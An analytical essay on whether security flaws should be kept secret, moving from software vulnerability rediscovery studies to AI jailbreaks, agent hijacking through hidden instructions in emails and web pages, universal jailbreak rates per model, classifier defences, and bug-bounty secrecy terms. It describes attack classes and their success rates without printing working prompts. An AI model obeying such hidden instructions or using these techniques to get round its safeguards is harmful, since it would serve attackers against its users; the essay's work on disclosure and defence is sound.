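Software makers are often slow to fix bugs. Anderson cites a 1980s study which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also often delay installing fixes, sometimes sensibly, because an update can stop a critical system from working. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks used published flaws for which a fix was already available. These delays favour secrecy, at least for a while, because publication helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only when they act on it.

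Bugs aren't always independent either. Banks use special processors to protect cash machine PINs, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Publication could be blamed for this, although the flaws had been there all along and the banks had unknowingly built a payment system on them.

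Attackers also don't search at random. In the early 1990s, Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch the show legally, worked hard to break the encryption. Evaluators whom a company pays to test its product are often less determined.

Even with random searching, the attacker has the advantage when a system has a very large number of rare bugs. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the one the attacker found is roughly one in a thousand.

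### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

If software has very many flaws, finding and fixing them may do more harm than good. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used data on known vulnerabilities to ask whether it was worth looking for more. As Anderson explains the argument, fixing one flaw hardly makes a program more difficult to attack, because so many remain. But anyone who hasn't installed the fix becomes an easy target, because attackers now know exactly what to do. Rescorla found that discovery was reducing the number of flaws very slowly, and argued that disclosure should be delayed.

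His argument depends on two factual claims. One is that attackers probably wouldn't have found the same flaw by themselves. The other is that there are so many flaws that removing some makes little difference. Andy Ozment, another researcher at Cambridge, tested both claims.

Ozment tested the claim about attackers by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one finder for the same flaw in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his result as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another. Ozment warned that some of these finders may have worked together, which would make the rate too high. But a second finder also had only a short time to get credit, which would make it too low.

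Ozment found in his dissertation that people were discovering vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system, at a decreasing rate. This suggests fixing flaws can eventually make a program harder to attack. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually concerned with security, and a company that keeps adding features to its software also introduces new flaws.

Ozment's findings weaken Rescorla's case but don't refute it. Microsoft recorded only one finder for 92% of the flaws. Whether an 8% rediscovery rate is high enough to justify publication depends on how much harm publication does, which Ozment's count doesn't measure.

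### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already knows about. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ by a factor of two or more.

Herr and colleagues collected records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on only two rediscovered flaws out of 57. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

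These rates could be too low because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, and criminals have no reason to report one at all. Some records are also incomplete. In 2014, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. On the other hand, finders may not be fully independent, because researchers tend to look where others have just found something. Several of the Android duplicates concerned the Stagefright flaws, which became public at a security conference in 2015.

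Herr and colleagues suggested in the first edition of their study that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed that estimate from the revised edition, where they acknowledge that nobody outside government knows how the government's flaws compare with the ones they studied. They also removed some false duplicates, which lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

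Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied flaws that people were actually keeping secret. Their data, obtained for the RAND Corporation, came from a group they call BUSBY, whose researchers find zero-days and write exploits for them. It covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, more than half of which used flaws still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders would typically discover and disclose 0.87% of the flaws in such a stockpile over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, although the figure reached 40% over the full 14 years.

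The studies found different rates partly because they looked at different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers, often after finding them with automated tools that anyone can run. BUSBY wanted flaws useful for breaking into systems, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that its researchers may have used different methods from people who publish. Ablon and Bogart also counted only cases in which a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same one. RAND's sample is much smaller, and other researchers can't check it because the data are confidential. Herr's rates are probably a better guide to a flaw found in routine testing, and RAND's to one that took a specialist months to find.

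Even for specialists' flaws, 5.76% may be too low. Ablon and Bogart also estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider discloses the flaw behind it. If the risk is constant, as they assume, that is about 13.5% a year. The two figures needn't agree, because they come from different subsets of the data and 5.76% is a median with a wide spread around it. But the higher figure is close to Herr's. People who quote only the lower one make secrecy look safer than it appears from RAND's own data.

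Some people in the exploit trade think that secrets expire even sooner. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, who works for the exploit supplier Exodus, puts the average shelf life at about a year. That is only one supplier's impression, but the few exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders also had short lives, averaging 1.4 years.

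The secrecy argument depends on the chance that *attackers* will find the flaw, which none of these figures measures. A second finder who reports the flaw to the maker does no harm, and a spy agency that finds it and says nothing doesn't appear in either study. The rates do show that a claim like "nobody else will find this" is often wrong.

### What happens after publication

How much a published flaw helps attackers depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication mainly helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. The most skilled attackers may already know about the flaw, and the least skilled can't use it unless someone gives them a finished tool.

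Attackers in the middle may not need long to build an exploit. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit and finished almost a third within a week. AI systems could be much faster, since Astra built its browser exploit in 29 hours. A user who installs updates once a month could be too late with or without AI.

Releasing a fix can reveal a flaw even if the software's maker says nothing about it, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches people to find vulnerabilities, warns that a small, clean fix can give attackers an unusually precise description of the flaw. The company still wants makers to release fixes promptly, but suggests they consider how much each one reveals.

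Defenders benefit from publication only if they can do something about the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software is a favourable case because makers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to most users. They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, which few landlords would want to pay for. Flaws in computer chips can be similarly hard to repair. Computer Architecture Today notes that publishing the Spectre flaw in processors led people to devise protections they might not have devised otherwise, but that these could still have come too late if attackers had moved faster.

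Publishing a flaw can also make the maker fix it. Anderson says his team had often seen companies keep quiet about bugs and release fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage. In one case, his team gave a company time to fix a flaw before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. In another, companies told their customers that a published attack was "not important", and the customers did nothing. Anderson publishes attacks as part of his work, so he is not neutral, and a few anecdotes don't show how makers usually behave. But his experience explains why many researchers now tell the maker first and set a date for publication. He also cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu, who disagree with Rescorla and argue for either faster disclosure or more legal liability for makers.

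Trying to keep a flaw secret can speed up its release. In February 2003, Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had described at a trial. The three had rushed out a talk and a technical report in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

### A worked example

We can combine these considerations in a simple calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose a flaw affects every user of a program. If everyone keeps it secret, the maker takes 12 months to fix it. If the finder sets a deadline, the maker fixes it after 3 months and the finder publishes the details, but 20% of users don't install the fix for another 6 months. In each month before the fix, attackers have a probability *p* of finding the flaw independently.

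We can measure exposure in months of the whole user base, so one unit means attackers can reach every user for one month, or half of them for two. Under secrecy, attackers have about a 12p chance of finding the flaw during the year. If they find it, they do so halfway through on average and have 6 months to use it, so the expected exposure is 12p × 6, or 72p. With a deadline, the same reasoning gives 3p × 1.5, or 4.5p, before the fix. After publication, every attacker knows about the flaw, and the unpatched users add 20% × 6, or 1.2.

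Secrecy and publication put users at equal risk when 72p = 4.5p + 1.2, which gives a *p* of about 1.8% a month, or 19% a year. If attackers are more likely than that to find the flaw, secrecy is riskier than publication. This calculation is approximate, and an exact one puts the threshold at about 21% a year.

The table shows what happens if we treat each measured rate of rediscovery as the chance that attackers find the flaw.

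| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Exposure if secret | Exposure with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (Herr and colleagues) | 3.5% | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| Secret stockpile (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.76% | 0.36 | 1.22 |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 14.0% | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 1.47 | 1.29 |

Secrecy does better in every row except Android's, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If automatic updates left only 5% of users unpatched, the threshold would fall to about 0.4% a month, and secrecy would do worse at every rate except OpenSSL's. If the maker would have fixed the flaw in 6 months without a deadline, the threshold would rise to about 9% a month, far above any measured rate. The case for a deadline therefore depends largely on the belief that makers are slow without one.

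The example also makes secrecy look better than it is, because it assumes that when the maker releases a fix after 12 months, every user installs it immediately and attackers learn nothing from it. If 20% of users again took 6 months to install it, and attackers could work out the flaw from the fix, secrecy would lead to the same 1.2 units of exposure, only later. A deadline would then be better however small *p* was.

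In other respects the example favors publication too much, because it treats all exposure as equally harmful. A flaw that one spy agency uses against a few targets may do much less damage than one that every criminal can read about. If exposure after publication were twice as harmful, the threshold would double to about 3.6% a month, and secrecy would be the better choice in every row of the table.

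The calculation spreads the risk of rediscovery evenly over the year, but Herr and colleagues found that most second reports came early, which would give attackers longer to use the flaw. With their timing, exposure for Android is roughly 2.4 under secrecy and 1.6 with a deadline, while for Chrome it is about 1.1 under secrecy and 1.4 with a deadline. The better policy for each stays the same, but the gap between the policies grows for Android and shrinks for Chrome.

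The averages also don't show which users bear the risk. The 20% who don't install the fix might be careless, or they might be hospitals whose equipment would stop working if they updated it. Publishing the flaw after 3 months could protect most users but leave those hospitals worse off than never publishing it.

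## Are AI flaws and dangerous findings different from software flaws?

Some AI flaws are easier to handle than software flaws, because a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. But attackers can often replace a blocked jailbreak with a similar one. Some findings, such as a working recipe for a dangerous virus, also stay dangerous whatever the developer does to its model. The security case for secrecy is much stronger for such a recipe than for most jailbreaks.

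### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe made an early argument that publication may favour attackers more in AI than in software. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had announced in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, so it released the model in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

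OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team argued that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to understand the attack, and that security through obscurity doesn't work.

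Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often hold for software, but they object to assuming the same for AI. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders have an effective remedy that they can spread at a reasonable cost. They also think researchers shouldn't justify publishing a finding by saying that another group will soon publish it, since every group could say the same. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

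Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is the lack of remedies. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can fix. Software might detect the fake voice, but someone would have to monitor telephone calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

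They were considering research that gives people new abilities, such as generating text or speech. A jailbreak is more like a software flaw, because it defeats the safeguards of a particular product, and the owner can change that product. Their questions also apply to jailbreaks, though their pessimism about remedies may not.

### Would attackers find a jailbreak anyway?

The red-teaming competition that CAISI helped to analyse suggests that determined people can break any current model. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 target models. The contest tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, though both attacks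 use text to make a model do something it should refuse.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But for every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants don't seem to have been running out of attacks.

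But they didn't necessarily find the same ones. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of the groups each came from a single person, and the fifth came from nine people. One of the single-person approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and nobody else submitted anything close to it. The competition lasted only three weeks, so these figures can't show how long a particular attack would stay secret, but they suggest that exact rediscovery is fairly uncommon.

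Whether others will rediscover the same flaw matters less if an attacker can easily find a substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the testers assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

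| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The zeros also don't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI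 Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The premise that attackers would not soon find the detail is therefore weak for Grok 4.5. If its developer keeps one jailbreak secret, an attacker with the right tools can find another for about $58. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would be much harder to replace, so publishing it before a fix would give attackers something valuable. A developer with worse safeguards gains less security by hiding any single jailbreak, although it may have more reason to fear embarrassment.

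Publishing the ranking probably helps customers and regulators more than it helps attackers. Attackers could use it to choose a model, and Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could try another. But an attacker can test several chatbots in an afternoon without the ranking, while a hospital or ministry choosing a model can't easily run hundreds of thousands of test prompts.

### How much would a published jailbreak help?

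A published jailbreak can be more immediately useful to an attacker than a published software flaw. Someone who reads about a software flaw may still need weeks to build an exploit, but a jailbreak is already an exploit, and anyone can copy the text. UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of two systems released six months apart. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability, but needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. The second system probably also had better safeguards, so publication doesn't explain the whole difference. But UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, so novices would gain the most from a published one.

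Publishing a jailbreak could also harm companies other than the one whose model it was written for. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 hijacking attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So an attack on a strong model is more dangerous to publish, even if that model's developer has fixed the flaw, because weaker models may still have it. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model, and shared the full set only with the British and American government institutes.

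Withholding the exact wording of prompts may protect less than one would expect. Timm and colleagues assumed that developers would already have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas, which often still worked. Knowing which classes of attack work can evidently save an attacker a lot of effort, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much. Against Grok 4.5, random combinations of techniques produced a universal jailbreak 6.3% of the time and the expert's combinations 77% of the time, about 12 times as often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%, a 26-fold difference. The charts in the public version of the study label techniques by number, which seems a reasonable precaution.

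But the know-how is already spreading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A developer that withholds details of a class of attack should therefore have some reason to think attackers don't know about it yet.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who uses one may get a wrong answer. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But other jailbreaks lowered the score much less, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable. It would therefore be unwise to publish a working jailbreak on the assumption that the answers will be bad.

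### How quickly can developers fix jailbreaks?

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because Google's Gemini did badly in FAR.AI's tests and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

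An experiment by Peng, Michael and colleagues, *Rapid Response* (2024), supports the critics. The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. The model wrote many similar examples, which the researchers used to train a filter. New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks the researchers altered in ways the filter hadn't seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests.

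These results come from models that are now old. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, while a real attacker could keep changing the attack until it got past the new filter. And the method works only if the developer sees an example, which is a good reason to tell developers about jailbreaks but not necessarily to tell everyone else.

Anthropic's experience suggests that both sides are partly right. The company reported that its first safeguard classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It invited outsiders to attack the system, and they found one universal jailbreak. Further testing revealed two broad categories of attack that still worked, and Anthropic announced a redesigned system the following year. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the new version, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability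 and no universal jailbreak.

That last result depends on a strict definition of a successful attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got seven detailed answers wouldn't have counted, though seven out of eight exceeds the 75% that Timm and colleagues require. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 provides some independent support for the company's general approach.

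A developer can probably block a known family of jailbreaks quickly, but needs much longer to build safeguards that resist families it hasn't seen. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested resulted from more than a year of repeated improvement. A short embargo on a jailbreak may be enough for the first kind of fix, but an embargo that lasts until the developer has solved the general problem may be permanent.

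Good remedies also have to spread to other developers. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a class with a known defence. Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not using such defences. Anthropic says its first classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the new ones add about 1%. Anthropic published the new design, so rivals can learn from it. If the company had kept it secret to make its own system slightly harder to attack, users of other models might have been less safe.

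### Hosted models and released weights

How well a fix works depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so when the developer changes a classifier there, every user's next question goes through the new version. Users don't have to install an update, so none can delay it, as a fifth of users did in the previous section's worked example. Attackers also can't study the update to work out the flaw, though they can test which of their old jailbreaks still work.

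This makes it safer to publish a jailbreak after the developer has fixed a hosted model than to publish most software flaws after a patch. The developer should first check that close variations no longer work and that the jailbreak doesn't work on other companies' models. If both are true, there is little security reason to keep the jailbreak secret.

Released weights are very different, because the developer can't recall or change the copies people have downloaded. UK AISI notes that attackers can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models.

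Keeping jailbreaks for a released model secret does little to protect the public from someone running his own copy, even though the jailbreaks will work on that copy forever. An attacker who can remove the refusals altogether hardly needs a jailbreak. Secrecy may still protect a business that uses the released model in its own chatbot, where outsiders can't change the weights, or a hosted model on which the same jailbreak works. Secrecy is more useful before release, because the developer can still decide not to release the weights if red-teamers find that the model gives dangerous help.

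### How much does it help to hide a defence?

Some mathematical evidence also suggests that secrecy about a defence can help. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models that classify images. Each attack tries to make the model misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker can't experiment on the target model, so he works out the changes on a substitute, which may or may not have defences against such attacks, and hopes that they also work on the target.

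The attacks worked best when the substitute matched the target. The table shows the target's average error rate on pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Attacker's substitute | Target without defences | Target with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Without defences | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| With defences | 31.3% | 32.3% |

If the attacker knows the defender's choice, he picks the matching substitute. The defender should then always use defences and accept an error rate of 32.3%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by being unpredictable. Suppose she leaves the defences off 8.1% of the time. An attacker using a substitute without defences then causes an average error rate of

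0.081 × 57.4 + 0.919 × 30.0 ≈ 32.2%

and he does equally well with the other substitute. Secrecy has saved the defender about 0.1 percentage points.

This is a simplified version of the study's calculation. Fenaux and colleagues analysed each attack separately and found that an attacker who knew the defender's choice gained an average of 0.33 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.46 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gains fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Their conclusion that transparency can harm security is true in their model, but the harm is very small.

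The result doesn't carry over well to language models. A chatbot's developer can't hide whether safeguards exist, as the study's defender does, because the chatbot reveals that it has them whenever it refuses a request. A chatbot's attacker can also try thousands of questions and learn from the answers, whereas the study's attacker gets no feedback from the target. Both differences make secrecy less useful for chatbots. But a full description of a classifier would reveal much more than whether a defence exists, and could help an attacker more than the study suggests. Someone would have to measure that with language models, for example by giving only one of two groups of red-teamers a description of the safeguard.

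### Findings that stay dangerous after a fix

Suppose a red-teamer uses a jailbreak to get accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer then blocks the jailbreak. It may now be safe to publish the jailbreak, but not the instructions, because they would work even for someone who had never used the model.

The instructions are what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2011 paper, called an information hazard. He distinguishes several types, including specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and general ideas, which can be hazardous even without the details needed to carry them out. Information can also be hazardous because it draws attention to something. A terrorist may face a long list of publicly known weapons, and experts who keep worrying about one of them may show him which to concentrate on.

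Bostrom's types differ in how much secrecy they can justify. The danger of specific data is comparatively easy to assess, because an expert can judge whether the instructions would work and whether they are already in textbooks. The danger of drawing attention is much harder to assess, and a developer could use it to justify withholding almost any warning. Even a statement that a model refuses questions about a certain poison draws attention to the poison. A developer that relies on this reason should at least explain why attackers wouldn't already have thought of the threat.

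Some knowledge helps attackers far more than defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe give uranium enrichment as an example. Publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without making either country much safer, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Some biological research is similar. If scientists have no vaccine for a virus and little prospect of making one, instructions for producing the virus do little to help them protect people.

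The dispute over two bird flu papers shows how hard this reasoning can be to apply. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers describing altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. That December, a board that advised the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

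Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could use the list of mutations to look for dangerous strains in birds, and that vaccine researchers needed the details. Opponents argued that a hostile government or a skilled individual could use the papers to create a pandemic, and that even a well-meaning laboratory might let the virus escape. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, which they did for about a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

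The American board reconsidered in March, after both teams had revised their papers. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The board had concluded that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse and that the data might improve surveillance. Fouchier had also made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

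The outcome doesn't show that the board was wrong to hesitate. No attack that used the papers has come to light, but such attacks would be very rare even if publication had made them more likely. Unlike most readers of a system card, the board's members could read the full papers. They also didn't work for the laboratories, and they changed their advice when they learned more. Their disagreement over Fouchier's paper suggests that informed, independent people can reach different conclusions about the same details.

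The dilemma is less severe for most AI red-teaming. The H5N1 teams had made a scientific discovery, and its details were the main thing they had to report. A red-teamer usually wants to report that a model gave dangerous help, and can say how often it did so and how experts rated the answers without publishing any of them. An information hazard therefore justifies withholding the instructions, but not the success rate.

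### Claude Mythos Preview and unpatched software

AI systems that find software flaws give developers another strong reason for secrecy. In 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* recounts Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Mythos also produced 181 usable attacks on Firefox, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two.

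Anthropic published selected examples and withheld details of flaws that the software's makers hadn't yet patched. Changing the model wouldn't make those details safe to publish, because the flaws are in other companies' products. As with the zero-days that Astra found, this is a strong security reason for secrecy, but it applies to each flaw only until a fix is available and most users have had time to install it.

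The same reason doesn't cover everything that Anthropic left out. Schneier on Security complains that the company didn't say how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. An overall error rate wouldn't reveal where any flaw is. Anthropic did say that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample, but that isn't the rate of false alarms in its unfiltered output. If Mythos produces thousands of false alarms, attackers still need experts to sort through them, and the model is less dangerous than the published examples suggest.

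The choice of partners also affects who benefits from the secrecy. Schneier on Security notes that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers, and approves of giving the makers of that software early access. But hospitals and power companies use specialised equipment that the 50 partner organisations may never examine. An attacker who understood this equipment could use a similar model to find its flaws, while the defenders who understood it best had no access to Mythos.

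### Will AI make secrets expire sooner?

According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle repeated many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This suggests that other people could find some of the same flaws without Mythos. But repeating a published finding is easier than making a new one, because the searcher already knows there is something to find. Aisle's results therefore don't show how likely an attacker is to find the flaws Anthropic kept secret.

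The effect of AI on rediscovery depends on how much different searches overlap. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and a developer's model finds one. If an attacker's model then finds 500 flaws at random, it has a 5% chance of finding that one too. If both models tend to find the same 1,000 easy flaws, the chance rises to 50%. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so their searches may well overlap. But each search is partly random, and in a program with very many flaws, two models could spend months finding different ones.

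Even with little overlap, AI could raise the rate of rediscovery by making searches cheaper. One flaw went unreported for 27 years despite a great deal of human attention, and historical rates of rediscovery reflect how slowly people work. If attackers can run a thousand searches for the price of one expert's salary, those rates will be too low. In the previous section's example, secrecy would become the worse policy if the rate were only about four times Ablon and Bogart's lower estimate.

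AI can also help makers write and test fixes, which would shorten how long they need secrecy. But a small team of volunteers who receive hundreds of reports at once may take longer to handle each one, even with an AI assistant. A developer that plans to keep its findings secret should therefore estimate how fast the makers can work through them, and test how many of the same flaws other available models can find.

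## Can details be released later, in part, or only to some people?

The fourth premise of the secrecy argument is that no narrower form of release would avoid the harm. This is often the easiest premise to challenge, because a developer can usually delay publishing a detail, publish part of it, or show it to only a few people. Software researchers have decades of experience with delayed release. AI developers have adopted some of their methods, but the two largest bounty programmes for biological jailbreaks leave out eventual publication by the finder.

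### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed system first and publishing after an agreed delay. Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can read patients' records in a hospital booking program. She and the maker would then go through five steps:

1. She reports the flaw to the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real.
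3. They agree on an embargo, a period during which neither of them publishes.
4. The maker writes a fix and sends it to the hospitals.
5. They publish, so that hospitals know why they should install the fix and other makers can look for the same mistake.

Hall and colleagues contrast reporting a flaw privately to its maker and publishing it later with full disclosure, in which the finder immediately tells everyone everything, perhaps before any defence exists. They describe both the private report and the later publication as widely accepted best practice. The report gives the maker time to act, and publication informs everyone else the flaw affects.

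A maker could abuse this arrangement by ignoring the researcher and letting the embargo run on. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps to prevent that. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, it has accepted reports since 1988, arranged fixes among all affected makers, and published advisories afterwards. If a maker doesn't respond, CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after the report, with or without a fix. It can wait longer if a flaw is unusually hard to repair, or publish sooner if attackers are already using it.

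### Bounties that require silence

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers free access to a protected model and a set of harmful questions to try on it. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

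All participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's express permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish anything participants submit, with no time limit.

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biological bounty would become an ongoing private programme, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Here too, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five questions. Its agreement covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. Taken literally, this includes jailbreaks that OpenAI has since fixed, though Anthropic's wording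 is more explicit.

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks very differently. In mid-2026 it opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It has a similar rule for ordinary security flaws in its own systems. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, which could still block publication if the confirmation never came.

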